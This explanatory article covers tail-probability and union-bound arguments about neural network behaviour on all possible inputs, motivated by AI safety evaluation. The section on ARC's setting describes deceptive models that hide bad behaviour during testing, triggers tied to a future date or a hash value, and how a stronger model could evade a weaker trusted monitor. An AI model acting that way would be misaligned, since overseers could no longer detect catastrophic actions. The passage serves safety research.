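# Tail-probability arguments about neural network behaviour on all possible inputs

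## What does a tail-probability argument about a neural network say?

A tail-probability argument starts from the small chance that a neural network misbehaves on one input and tries to reach a conclusion about every input it could receive. The tails of a probability distribution are the regions far from its average, where the rare values lie. A neural network is a function that turns each input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output, using a very large number of adjustable constants called weights, which are set during training. Mathematicians use tail-probability arguments to study networks with random weights. Researchers in AI safety would like to use them on trained models, to find out whether a model could do something disastrous on an input that nobody has tested. Whether the argument works depends first on which quantity is random.

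### Three places where chance can enter

Write f(w, x) for the output of a network with weights w on input x.

The weights can be random while the input stays fixed. Engineers usually draw each weight independently from a fixed distribution before training, and the resulting network is called a random network. The per-input probability is the chance that a random network shows a given behaviour on one fixed input.

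The input can be random while the weights stay fixed, as when a company tests a trained model on a random sample of user questions. The share of inputs on which the network misbehaves is its failure rate. This rate depends on both the network and the input distribution. The same weights could fail on one in a million ordinary questions and on one in ten questions from people trying to break the model.

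Finally, the output can be random even when the weights and input are fixed. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), and the software around it then samples a token according to those probabilities. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) isolate this randomness by fixing a query and asking what fraction of sampled outputs show a behaviour, which they call the query's elicitation probability. Many of their queries had elicitation probabilities above zero but below 0.01, and repeated sampling sometimes produced useful instructions in response to a query that the model refused on most attempts.

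The same theory covers models that sample their outputs. In *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that does theoretical research on AI safety, Hilton suggests treating the randomness in sampling as extra random bits alongside the input. The model is then a deterministic function of a longer input, and its failure rate accounts for the randomness in both the original input and the sampling.

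### The order of the quantifiers

Let bad(w, x) equal 1 if the network with weights w misbehaves on input x, and 0 otherwise. Let δ and ε be small numbers, and let D be a distribution over inputs. Three claims about bad(w, x) are easy to confuse.

The per-input claim is that, for each input, most weight draws behave well:

For every x, Pr over w of [bad(w, x) = 1] ≤ δ.

The all-inputs claim is that, for most weight draws, every input goes well:

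Pr over w of [bad(w, x) = 1 for at least one x] ≤ δ.

The failure-rate claim is that, for these particular weights w, most inputs go well:

Pr over x from D of [bad(w, x) = 1] ≤ ε.

The purpose of a tail-probability argument is to guarantee that one network avoids the behaviour on every input in a stated set, and only the all-inputs claim gives this guarantee. It differs from the per-input claim only in placing "every x" inside the probability rather than outside it. An example with two networks and two inputs is enough to show that the two claims are not equivalent.

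| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | misbehaves | behaves |
| Network B | behaves | misbehaves |

Suppose there are two networks and two inputs, and each network misbehaves on a different input. If a coin toss decides which network is used, the chance of misbehaviour on each input is one half, and each network misbehaves on half of the inputs. But the chance of getting a network that behaves on both inputs is zero. The same can happen when the probabilities are small. Suppose there are a million networks and a million inputs, and network number k misbehaves only on input number k. For a network chosen uniformly at random, the chance of misbehaviour on any given input is one in a million. Each network's failure rate on uniformly random inputs is also one in a million, but every network still misbehaves on one input.

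The all-inputs claim implies the per-input claim with the same δ, because a network that misbehaves on x misbehaves on at least one input. If the per-input probability is at most δ for every input, then the average failure rate of random networks is also at most δ, whatever D is. Markov's inequality states that the chance of a non-negative quantity reaching a given level is at most its mean divided by that level, so at most a fraction δ/ε of random networks have a failure rate of ε or more. With δ = 10^-12 and ε = 10^-6, that is at most one network in a million.

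This extends the argument from each input to most inputs, for most random networks. Extending it to all inputs takes a further step, usually the union bound, which adds up the per-input probabilities and helps only if the total is small. A claim about most weight draws also doesn't automatically cover a trained network, because training does not pick weights at random. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* says that treating a trained network as a randomly sampled one would produce a terrible estimate of its chance of catastrophe.

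### How fast the tails fall

These arguments start from very small probabilities, which come from concentration bounds. A concentration bound is an upper limit on the probability that a random quantity lies far from its mean. This distance is usually measured in standard deviations. The standard deviation, written σ, is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

The chance that a Gaussian (normal) variable lands t or more standard deviations above its mean is at most exp(-t^2/2). *Mathematics of Data Science* (Bandeira, Singer and Strohmer, 2026) gives the standard proof. If X is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and λ is any positive number, then X is at least t exactly when exp(λX) is at least exp(λt). By Markov's inequality, the chance of this is at most the mean of exp(λX) divided by exp(λt). That mean is exp(λ^2/2), so the chance is at most exp(λ^2/2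 - λt). This bound is smallest when λ = t, where it equals exp(-t^2/2).

| Distance above the mean | Bound exp(-t^2/2) | Exact Gaussian tail |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard deviations | 0.011 | 0.00135 |
| 6 standard deviations | 1.5 × 10^-8 | 9.9 × 10^-10 |
| 12 standard deviations | 5.4 × 10^-32 | 1.8 × 10^-33 |

Doubling the distance from the mean raises the bound to its fourth power, but the probability of a draw beyond that distance never reaches zero. About 99.7% of draws from a Gaussian fall within three standard deviations of the mean, which is why the textbook *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) treats the range of a Gaussian as "almost" bounded.

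Few quantities in a network are exactly Gaussian, so the theory uses a wider class. A variable is sub-Gaussian if its tails fall at least as fast as those of some normal distribution. Formally, X with mean μ is sub-Gaussian if, for some σ > 0, the mean of exp(λ(X - μ)) is at most exp(σ^2 λ^2/2) for every real λ. Here σ need not be the standard deviation of X. Almost the same proof as above then shows that the probability that X is at least t from its mean, on either side, is at most 2 exp(-t^2/(2σ^2)).

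Every bounded variable is sub-Gaussian, but the square of a Gaussian has an upper tail too heavy to be sub-Gaussian. The square of a standard Gaussian has mean 1 and standard deviation √2, and the probability that it is at least 12 standard deviations above its mean is about 2 × 10^-5. Assuming Gaussian tails would underestimate that probability by a factor of roughly 10^28.

Hoeffding's inequality extends the bound to sums. Let X_1, ..., X_n be independent variables with mean zero, and let |X_i| never exceed a_i. Then

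Pr[|X_1 + ... + X_n| ≥ t] ≤ 2 exp(-t^2 / (2(a_1^2 + ... + a_n^2))).

Bandeira and colleagues stress that this inequality holds at every fixed n, whereas the central limit theorem describes only the limit as n grows. The difference matters because real networks have a fixed size. The proof uses independence to write the mean of a product as a product of means, and without independence the inequality can fail badly.

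The inequality applies whether the weights or the inputs are random. For random weights, suppose a single neuron multiplies each of n fixed input values x_1, ..., x_n by a weight of +1 or -1, chosen by a coin toss, and adds the results. The sum has mean zero, and its standard deviation is the length of the input vector, the square root of x_1^2 + ... + x_n^2. By Hoeffding's inequality, the sum lies t or more standard deviations from zero with probability at most 2 exp(-t^2/2). This bound requires the input to be fixed before the coin tosses. Someone who sees the weights first can set every x_i equal to its weight, which makes the sum n, or √n times the length of that input. Such an input exists for every draw of the weights, and for n = 10,000 its sum is 100 standard deviations from zero.

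If a tester runs a network with fixed weights on n independent random inputs, the observed share of failures differs from the true failure rate by d or more with probability at most 2 exp(-2nd^2). *High-dimensional subset recovery in noise* (2008) includes a bound of this form among its standard tail bounds. With ten thousand tests, the observed share is within two percentage points of the true rate, except with probability of about 0.0007. The bound is much less useful for rare failures, because estimating the rate to within one in a million at the same confidence would take four trillion tests.

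Part of that weakness comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on how large each term could be but not on how rarely it is large. Bernstein's inequality also uses the variance. Consider a sum of a million independent terms, each of which is 0 except with probability 10^-4, when it is +1 or -1 with equal chance. Hoeffding's bound on the probability that the sum reaches 100 in absolute value is 1.99, which is uninformative because probabilities never exceed 1, while Bernstein's bound is about 10^-16.

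### What "never" can mean for a sampled output

Concentration bounds leave a small positive probability behind. Language models have a positive probability built into their last step as well. A model computes a score z_i, called a logit, for each token i in its vocabulary, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + ... + exp(z_V)),

where V is the number of tokens. The exponential of a finite number is always positive. As the complexity theorist Fortnow (2026), in *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, observes, neural nets in the abstract therefore never give zero weight to any output. (In deployed software, rounding and rules that discard unlikely tokens can remove part of this tail.) A token whose logit lies 20 below the highest has a probability of at most exp(-20), or about 2 × 10^-9. Over a billion draws it could still turn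 up about twice.

Under plain softmax sampling, then, "this model never produces that token" is false for every network and every input. The claim can distinguish between networks only if "never" refers to something other than the sampled output. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, run the model at temperature 0, so it always emits the token with the highest logit. A given token either has the highest logit on an input or doesn't, and there may be no input on which it does. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same convention.

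"Never" could also mean that no query has an elicitation probability above a chosen threshold τ. Jones and colleagues count the share of queries that exceed such a threshold. Under either definition, the behaviour can still occur. A model whose top-ranked answer is harmless on every input can still give a harmful one when users sample from it. Small probabilities also accumulate over many queries. If 10,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of 10^-4, the probability that at least one produces the behaviour is about 63%.

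### Why rare behaviour matters

Jones and colleagues point out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If a model fails on one query in ten million, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly find no failures, but a billion queries from the same distribution will produce about a hundred.

Some users' queries also do not follow that distribution, because these users search for failures on purpose. The Alignment Research Center notes that they may put more resources into the search than the developer's testers did. An input that is extremely rare in ordinary use can become common once someone finds it and shares it. This is a form of distribution shift, a change between the inputs used in testing and those the network receives in use.

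A harder case is a model that behaves differently under a condition absent from testing. Hilton describes a model that checks on every input whether the year 2032 has arrived. It behaves exactly as its developers want until then, and does something completely different afterwards. Testers could change the dates on the newspaper articles they give it, but a capable model might detect the inconsistencies that remain. A cleaner version uses a cryptographic hash function, which is quick to compute and hard to run backwards. If a model misbehaved only on inputs whose hash began with a long string of zeros, testers might have no feasible way to find such an input.

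### ARC's setting

ARC turns these worries into a mathematical problem with three ingredients: a model M, a distribution D over its inputs, and a catastrophe detector C, which returns 1 if an output is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is

Pr over x from D of [C(M(x)) = 1].

The weights are fixed and the input is random, so the tail probability is a failure rate. ARC's main example is an AI engineering assistant that receives a project description and suggests an action. An action is catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world, such as creating a doomsday device. ARC assumes that developers can use C, which flags catastrophic actions, during training, but that running it on every output afterwards isn't practical. Otherwise they could block whatever it flagged.

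D can be designed to provoke failures rather than to represent ordinary use. A red team, a group that tries to provoke failures, usually hands over the particular inputs it has found. ARC proposes to treat the team's whole procedure for generating inputs as D, and to estimate how likely that procedure is to produce a catastrophic input, even if it has never yet done so. In the 2032 case, testers who cannot write one convincing article from the future could randomise the president's name and other details, hoping that some combination is convincing.

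The estimate could be useful without being precise. ARC is mainly concerned about deceptive models, which pretend to be benign during testing. Such a model will presumably misjudge its situation occasionally and act catastrophically while being tested. If so, its failure rate, however small, should be far higher than that of a benign model, which would have to cause a complicated catastrophe by accident.

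That reasoning depends heavily on the detector, and ARC concedes that it does not know how to build a good enough one. Its default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model check the stronger model's suggestions. The weaker model would have more time to think and could question the stronger one. Even a small chance of recognising each catastrophic action would be enough to distinguish deceptive models from benign ones. But if the weaker model has no chance of recognising some catastrophic actions, and the stronger model can tell which ones, a deceptive model could take those actions and still have an estimated failure rate of zero. The comparison also fails if benign models set off false alarms more often than deceptive models slip up.

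Even with a perfect detector, the tail probability would be hard to estimate. Wu and Hilton use the term low probability estimation for estimating the probability of a model behaviour too rare to appear in a feasible random sample. With n random inputs, a tester can measure failure rates well above 1/n. When the rate is far below 1/n, the sample almost always contains no failures, so a rate of 10^-10 looks the same as a rate of 10^-20.

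## When do small probabilities for each input add up to a guarantee for all of them?

A proof can establish a probability of 10^-20, which is too small to measure by sampling. When the weights are random, a concentration bound limits the chance that the network misbehaves on any one input. The simplest way to combine those chances over every input in the stated set is the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one event is at most the sum of the events' chances. The weights are the random quantity in all the network examples below.

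### The union bound and its threshold

Take N inputs, and suppose that on each of them the output f(w, x) of a random network is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Count an output of tσ or more as misbehaviour. Each per-input probability is then at most exp(-t^2/2), and adding up N of them gives

Pr over w of [f(w, x) ≥ tσ for at least one x] ≤ N exp(-t^2/2).

To bring the right-hand side down to a chosen failure chance d, t must be at least

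√(2(ln N + ln(1/d))).

If misbehaviour starts only at or above this threshold, a random network avoids it on all N inputs with probability at least 1 − d. When it does, even an opponent who studies the weights before choosing one of these inputs cannot make the network misbehave.

For inputs of 100 bits, N is 2^100, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and ln N is 69.3. That term alone puts the threshold at 11.8 standard deviations. Requiring a failure chance of at most one in a million raises it only to 12.9. The bound falls very quickly in this region, from about 6,700 at 11 standard deviations, which is useless as a limit on a probability, to 2.5 × 10^-7 at 13.

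There are 50,000^1000 possible prompts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, so ln N is about 10,820 and the threshold is 147 standard deviations. Requiring a failure chance of one in a million raises the threshold by less than 0.1. Because the threshold grows with the square root of ln N, it is only about 12 times as high as for 100 bits, even though the number of prompts has almost 4,700 digits. For the same reason, cutting the prompts to 250 tokens only halves the threshold.

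The threshold can also vary from input to input. Suppose all prompts of L tokens together get a share d/2^L of the failure chance. The shares for all lengths add up to d, so one argument covers prompts of every length. Ignoring the ln(1/d) term, the threshold is then about 15 standard deviations for a ten-token prompt and about 152 for a 1,000-token prompt. Vershynin's graduate textbook *High-Dimensional Probability* (2025) includes a general result of this kind for infinite sequences of sub-Gaussian variables, in which the allowance for the k-th variable grows as √(ln(2k)).

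A failure probability that sounds negligible for each input can be far too large to give a guarantee for all of them. If a random network has a 10^-9 probability of misbehaving on each of the 2^100 inputs, the expected number of inputs on which it misbehaves is 2^100 × 10^-9, or about 10^21. This number is also an upper bound on the probability of at least one failure, but it is useless because no probability exceeds 1. For the bound to guarantee a failure probability of at most 1%, the per-input probabilities would need to be below about 8 × 10^-33.

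### What dependence does

A network's outputs on different inputs all come from the same weights, so they are dependent, but the union bound still holds. Whenever any of the events happens, the number that happen is at least 1, so the chance that any happens is at most the expected number. That expected number is the sum of the events' probabilities, whether or not the events are independent. The bound is exact when no two events can happen together, and too large by a factor of N when all N events always happen together.

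The mean of the largest output has a similar upper bound. Let X_1, ..., X_N be Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let λ be any positive number. The exponential of λ times the largest X_i is at most the sum of all the exp(λX_i), and that sum has mean N exp(λ^2/2). Because the exponential function is convex, the mean of the largest X_i is at most (ln N)/λ + λ/2, which equals √(2 ln N) when λ = √(2 ln N). The X_i need not be independent, but Vershynin notes that if they are, the bound is nearly exact for large N. For 2^100 independent Gaussians, the bound is 11.8 and the largest would typically be about 11.5.

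A linear function shows how far dependence can pull the maximum below that limit. Let x have 100 coordinates, each +1 or -1, and let

f(w, x) = w_1 x_1 + ... + w_100 x_100,

where the weights are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 1/100. On each of the 2^100 inputs the output is Gaussian with standard deviation 1, so the union bound again gives 11.8. But, as with the single neuron and its coin-toss weights, the worst input gives each x_i the sign of w_i, and the output becomes

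|w_1| + ... + |w_100|.

The absolute value of a standard Gaussian has mean √(2/π), or about 0.8. The weights have standard deviation 1/10, so each |w_i| averages about 0.08 and the sum averages about 8.0. Vershynin gets the same figure from the Gaussian width of a cube, which is the average, over Gaussian random vectors g, of the largest value that g·x takes on the cube. For n coordinates the width is √(2/π) × n, which is divided by 10 here to match the weights' standard deviation.

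The sum of the absolute weights has a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the maximum lies between 6 and 10 for nearly all weight draws. The probability that it reaches 11.8 is below one in ten million, but the union bound on that probability is 1, which gives no information.

With n coordinates and weights of variance 1/n, the union bound gives about 1.18√n, while the true maximum averages about 0.80√n. The bound grows at the right rate but is about 1.5 times too high. The gap is much larger when measured in numbers of inputs. For n = 100, the function has 10^30 inputs, but about 10^15 independent Gaussians would be enough to produce a maximum of 8.0. The function's outputs are not independent, because they all depend on the same 100 random weights. If two inputs differ in a single coordinate, their outputs have a correlation of 0.98.

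### Why many expected failures do not prove that one exists

The union bound is a case of the first-moment method. Let Z be the number of inputs on which a random network misbehaves, and write E[Z] for its mean. Since Z is a whole number, Markov's inequality gives

Pr[Z ≥ 1] ≤ E[Z].

If the mean number of failures is small, most weight draws produce none. Most draws may still produce none when the mean is large, because a few draws could account for all the failures.

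Suppose one random network in a billion misbehaves on all 2^100 inputs and the others never misbehave. The probability of failure on each input is 10^-9 and the mean of Z is about 10^21, as in the earlier example, but the chance of any failure is one in a billion. If failures on different inputs were independent, the chance of no failures would be about exp(-10^21).

Failures can also come in smaller clusters. Suppose the inputs fall into groups of 10^24, where all members of a group fail together and different groups fail independently. There are then about 1.3 million groups, each with a failure chance of 10^-9, so the chance of at least one failure is about 0.0013. The mean of Z is still 10^21.

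The linear function has this property without being designed to have it. A standard Gaussian exceeds 10 with probability 7.6 × 10^-24, so on average over weight draws, about ten million of the 2^100 inputs have an output above 10. But no output can exceed the sum of the absolute weights, which reaches 10 in fewer than 1% of draws, so in all other draws no input has an output above 10. Almost the whole average comes from fewer than one draw in ten thousand, and those draws have, on average, more than a hundred billion such inputs each.

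Proving that failures do exist takes information about pairs of inputs. The second-moment method uses the inequality

Pr[Z ≥ 1] ≥ E[Z]^2 / E[Z^2].

Here E[Z^2] is the sum, over all ordered pairs of inputs, of the probability that the network fails on both. If failures are independent and E[Z] is large, this sum is only slightly larger than E[Z]^2, and the lower limit is close to 1. If the network fails on all N inputs together with probability δ, each pair contributes δ instead of δ^2. The sum is then N^2 δ, and the lower limit drops to δ, which is the exact probability of at least one failure.

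Vershynin sets exercises on the union bound and the second-moment method about n students, where each pair become friends independently with probability p. The random friendships take the place of random weights. With 10,000 students and p = 2(ln n)/n, the expected number of friendless students is about 10^-4, so by the union bound there are probably none. With p = (ln n)/(2n), the expected number is about 100. That average alone does not show that a friendless student is likely to exist, but the second-moment method does, and the pairwise probabilities it needs are easy to calculate here. The probability that two given students are both friendless is only 0.05% higher than if the two events were independent, so the chance that no student is friendless is at most about 1%.

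Even if random networks have 10^21 bad inputs on average, a typical network may have none. Showing that it has some also requires a bound on how often pairs of inputs fail together, which is usually harder to find for a network than the probability that a single input fails.

### Infinitely many inputs

Some networks take real numbers as inputs, and summing probabilities over infinitely many inputs gives no useful bound. The usual remedy is a covering net, a finite set of points such that every input lies within a chosen distance ε of one of them. The union bound is applied to the points in the net, and a separate argument limits how much the output can change between an input and a nearby net point.

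That argument needs a Lipschitz bound, a number L such that moving the input by a distance r changes the output by at most Lr. If every output on the net is below τ - Lε, then every output on the whole set is below τ. For Gaussian outputs with standard deviation at most σ and a net of M points, the threshold becomes

σ√(2(ln M + ln(1/d))) + Lε.

L depends on the weights too, so a proof needs a value that L rarely exceeds and must add the probability of exceeding it to d.

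Covering nets are enormous in high dimensions. In n dimensions, a ball of radius ε has ε^n times the volume of the unit ball, so covering the unit ball takes at least (1/ε)^n balls of radius ε. Vershynin proves that (1 + 2/ε)^n are enough. For 100 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the smallest net therefore has between 10^100 and about 10^132 points. Testing every point would be impossible, but the union bound uses only the logarithm of the number of points, ln M, which is proportional to the dimension. Making a fine net a thousand times finer adds only about 7 to ln M for each dimension.

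We can check this again on the linear function, with 100 standard Gaussian weights and x anywhere in the unit ball. Its largest output is the length of the weight vector, which is about 10. A net with ε = 0.1 needs at most 21^100 points, so the union bound gives 24.7 on the net, before the ln(1/d) term. The function's Lipschitz constant equals its largest output, so the largest output is at most 24.7 plus a tenth of itself. This gives a valid guarantee of at most 27.4, nearly three times the true value.

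Vershynin uses the same method to bound the operator norm of a random matrix, the greatest factor by which the matrix can lengthen a vector. This is relevant to networks because each layer of a standard network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights. The proof needs two nets, one for the input vector and one for the direction in which the result is measured. With ε = 1/4, each net has at most 9^n points in n dimensions. For a 100-by-100 matrix of independent standard Gaussians, there are therefore at most 9^200 pairs of points, and the union bound shows that the largest value over those pairs has a mean of at most 29.7. Correcting for the gaps between net points doubles this, which bounds the mean operator norm by about 59, while the true mean is at most 20.

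### Why nearby inputs are not separate chances

These net arguments give bounds that are too large, partly because the union bound counts each point of the net as a separate chance of an extreme output, even though neighbouring points have almost the same output.

Consider a network with 100-bit inputs in which 50 bits strongly affect the output and the other 50 barely affect it. The output on each input has a standard deviation of at most 1 over random weights. Setting the 50 minor bits to zero changes the output by an amount whose standard deviation is at most 0.01. If all these quantities are Gaussian with mean 0, the general limit on the mean of the largest output is 11.8. We can get a better limit by writing each output as the output with the minor bits at zero, plus a correction. Only 2^50 inputs have their minor bits at zero, and the largest output among them has mean at most 8.3.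 There are up to 2^100 corrections, but they are so small that the largest has mean at most 0.12. The total is about 8.4, so the minor bits add only about 0.1 to the limit.

Chaining repeats this decomposition at every scale. It uses a sequence of nets with spacings such as 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. To reach an input x, the chain starts at a nearby point in the coarsest net, moves to a nearer point in the next net, and continues with ever shorter steps. The output on x is the output at the starting point plus the changes along the steps. A fine net has vastly more points than a coarse one, but the steps between fine nets are short, so the changes in output have small standard deviations. A net with spacing ε contributes roughly ε√(ln N(ε)), where N(ε) is the size of the smallest such net. Adding up the contributions leads to Dudley's inequality:

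mean of the largest output ≤ C × (the integral of √(ln N(ε)) over all ε > 0),

where C is a constant that does not depend on the network or the input set. The integral on the right is called Dudley's integral.

In this inequality, the distance between two inputs is the standard deviation of the difference between their outputs. Two images that look different to a person can be close in this sense if random networks almost always give them similar outputs. *Chaining* (Vershynin, 2026) uses the inequality to bound random processes by their covering numbers, the sizes of their smallest nets. The steps of the chain account for the gaps between net points, so the argument does not need a separate Lipschitz constant. Dudley's integral shows how the maximum grows with the size and shape of the input set, but C is usually left unspecified, and without it the integral doesn't give a threshold in standard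 deviations.

Slepian's inequality compares two families of Gaussian outputs. Let X_1, ..., X_N and Y_1, ..., Y_N all have mean 0, and let each X_i have the same variance as Y_i. If every two X's are at least as correlated as the corresponding Y's, then the largest X is no more likely than the largest Y to reach any given threshold. The proof gradually changes the X's into the Y's and shows that the probability of reaching the threshold never falls along the way. The Y's can be chosen to be independent, so if no two outputs are negatively correlated, treating them as independent never understates the chance that at least one reaches the threshold.

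The Sudakov–Fernique inequality is a variant that does not require equal variances and compares the means of the two maxima. Vershynin uses it to compare the random matrix problem with the sum of two independent linear functions, one for each net in the earlier proof. The maximum of that sum is easy to calculate, and it shows that an m-by-n matrix of standard Gaussians has a mean operator norm of at most √m + √n. This gives the figure of 20 for a 100-by-100 matrix, about a third of what the nets gave.

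Comparison can also show that the maximum must be large when random networks give many inputs sufficiently different outputs. Suppose a set contains K inputs, and the outputs on any two of them differ by a random amount with standard deviation at least ε. Then the mean of the largest output is at least the mean of the largest of K independent Gaussians with standard deviation ε/√2. This is the main step in the proof of Sudakov's inequality. For the linear function on coordinates of +1 and -1, we can choose more than seven billion inputs such that any two differ in at least 20 of the 100 coordinates. The mean maximum must therefore be at least about 4. Its true value is 8.0, and the union bound gives 11.8.

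### How the shape of the tail changes the threshold

The threshold of √(2 ln N) depends on Gaussian tails. If the per-input probability of reaching t falls only as exp(-t), the union bound gives a threshold of t = ln N + ln(1/d). This grows with ln N instead of its square root, and for 2^100 inputs the ln N term alone is about 69 units. If the probability falls as t^-k, the threshold is (N/d)^(1/k).

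| Limit on the per-input tail | Threshold for 100 bits | Threshold for 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| exp(-t^2/2) | 11.8 | 147 |
| exp(-t) | 69 | 10,820 |
| t^-4 | 3.4 × 10^7 | about 10^1175 |
| t^-2 | 1.1 × 10^15 | about 10^2349 |

These figures leave out the failure chance d, which raises the threshold far more when the tail is heavy. Requiring d to be one in a million raises the exponential threshold for 100 bits from 69 to 83, but it multiplies the threshold for a t^-2 tail by 1,000. The last row applies when we know only the standard deviation of the output, because Chebyshev's inequality then limits the tail to t^-2. Dependence between inputs might make the true maximum much smaller, but the union bound cannot show this. If the outputs were independent and really had t^-2 tails, the largest of N would be around √N.

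Random weights can easily produce exponential tails. A network multiplies together weights from successive layers, and Vershynin shows that the product of two sub-Gaussian variables has a tail that falls at least exponentially fast, but not necessarily faster. A claim that real networks have Gaussian tails therefore needs separate evidence.

The central limit theorem does not give a small enough bound on the tail probability for each input. A sum of many independent terms is nearly Gaussian, but the Berry–Esseen theorem bounds the error in its tail probabilities only to order 1/√n for n terms. Pushing that bound below 2^-100 would take at least 2^200 terms, or about 10^60.

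Bernstein's inequality gives more useful limits for sums of n independent terms with exponential tails. In Vershynin's version, the bound on the sum's tail probability falls like a Gaussian tail out to about √n standard deviations and only exponentially beyond that. Ignoring constants, a sum of 1,000 terms has Gaussian-like tails out to about 32 standard deviations. That is well past the 11.8 needed to cover all 100-bit inputs, but far short of the 147 needed for all 1,000-token prompts.

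## How extreme is a random network on its worst input?

A threshold in standard deviations is useful only if we know how the output on each input is distributed, and in a wide random network it is close to Gaussian. In the results below the weights are random. The input is either fixed before the weights are drawn or chosen by someone who has seen them, and the network can behave very differently in the two cases. (For the reverse arrangement, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, take one draw of the weights and estimate its average output over random inputs.)

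### Why the output on a fixed input is nearly Gaussian

Each layer of a standard network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed function, called the activation function, to each resulting number. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The layers between the input and output are called hidden layers, and a layer's width is its number of neurons.

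Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, analyse a network with one hidden layer of k neurons:

f(w, x) = (a_1 ψ(w_1·x) + ... + a_k ψ(w_k·x)) / √k.

Here ψ is the activation function, each vector w_i has d independent Gaussian entries with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and each a_i is independently +1 or -1 with equal probability. The input x has d coordinates and length √d. Each w_i·x is then a standard Gaussian, so the output is a sum of k independent, identically distributed terms with mean 0. By the central limit theorem, it is approximately Gaussian when k is large. With ReLU, its variance is 1/2.

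In a deeper network, the neurons in a layer all depend on the same earlier weights, so they are not independent. Macci, Pacchiarotti and colleagues (2026) explain in *Functional Large Deviations for Wide Deep Neural Networks with Gaussian Initialization* that conditioning on the previous layer removes this dependence. Given the values in one layer, each neuron in the next adds them up with fresh Gaussian weights, so before its activation function it is exactly Gaussian at any width and independent of its neighbours. Its variance is the average of the squared values in the layer below. As that layer gets wider, the law of large numbers brings this average close to a constant, so the neuron is approximately Gaussian even without conditioning. The same argument works for any finite list of inputs, with a covariance matrix in place of the variance.

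As the hidden layers of a random network become infinitely wide, the network converges to a Gaussian process, a random function whose values on any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. Radford Neal described this limit in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer, and groups led by Jaehoon Lee and Alexander Matthews extended it to deep networks in 2018. Hanin (2021), in *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, proves convergence when the hidden widths tend to infinity while the depth and the input and output dimensions stay fixed. The weights need not be Gaussian. *Finite-Dimensional Gaussian Approximation for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) studies weights with other distributions that have finite moments.

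### What the limit leaves out

These theorems establish convergence in distribution, meaning that for each fixed threshold t, the probability that the output exceeds t approaches the Gaussian value as the width grows. But the width needed for a good approximation can depend on t. Suppose that, at width n, a variable is a standard Gaussian with probability 1 - 1/n and equals n otherwise. It converges to a standard Gaussian as n grows, but at n = 1,000,000 it exceeds 12 with probability about one in a million, whereas a standard Gaussian does so with probability 1.8 × 10^-33.

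So these theorems, like the central limit theorem, cannot provide the tail probabilities that a union bound needs. Treating the network as one random function instead of a list of outputs does not help either. *Large-width functional asymptotics for deep Gaussian neural networks* (Bracale, Favaro and colleagues, 2021) proves that the whole function converges to a continuous Gaussian process, so its maximum over a closed and bounded set of inputs also converges in distribution. This describes the typical maximum of an extremely wide network, but not the probability that the maximum is exceptionally large.

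### Tails at finite width

At finite width, the output on a fixed input is a Gaussian whose variance V is random. A very large output can come from an unlikely draw of the last layer's weights, an unusually large V, or both. The possibility of a large V makes the tails heavier than Gaussian.

Large deviation theory finds the most likely combination. A sequence of random quantities X_n satisfies a large deviation principle with speed n and rate function I if, roughly,

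Pr[X_n lies in B] ≈ exp(-n × the smallest value of I on B).

The approximation concerns only the exponent: the logarithm of the probability, divided by n, approaches the stated value.

Macci and colleagues prove a large deviation principle with speed n for networks whose hidden widths all grow at least in proportion to n. It applies to the network's output divided by √n, as a random function on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The depth and the input and output dimensions are fixed. The weights are independent Gaussians whose variance is one over the width of the preceding layer, and no neuron has a bias (a constant added to its weighted sum). The activation functions need only be Lipschitz, which allows ReLU.

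For one input and one hidden layer of width n, the rate function is

I(s) = the minimum over v of s^2/(2v) + J(v),

where J(v) is the rate at which the variance V takes the value v. The first term is the cost of an unlikely last layer, and it falls as v rises.

We can work this out fully if the activation function is ψ(z) = z and the input has length √d. Then J(v) = (v - 1 - ln v)/2, and the best v is (1 + √(1 + 4s^2))/2. For small s, I(s) ≈ s^2/2, as for a Gaussian. For large s, I(s) grows only in proportion to s. An output t standard deviations from zero therefore has a probability of roughly exp(-t^2/2) when t is well below √n, and about exp(-t√n) when t is far above √n.

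In this example, exp(-n I(s)) is also a strict upper bound at every width, by the same exponential-moment proof that gives the Gaussian bound, so a union bound can use it directly. At width 1,000, replacing the Gaussian bound with this one raises the threshold for 2^100 inputs slightly, from 11.8 standard deviations to 12.2. For all 1,000-token prompts, encoded as vectors of length √d, the threshold rises from 147 standard deviations to about 398.

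Very large outputs are more likely in deeper networks, because moderately large values in each layer multiply together. If a network with ψ(z) = z has m weight matrices, the probability of an output t standard deviations from zero falls roughly as exp(-c t^(2/m)) for very large t, where c depends on the width and on m. The exponent is proportional to t with two matrices and to √t with four. ReLU networks have the same powers of t.

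Earlier theorems of this kind were narrower. Three of the 2026 paper's authors had proved one for bounded activation functions and finite sets of inputs. Vogel's *Large Deviations of Gaussian Neural Networks with ReLU activation* (2024) covered ReLU, also for finite sets, and Macci and colleagues report and fix a gap in its proof. *Large deviation principles for convolutional Bayesian neural networks* (2026) covers convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

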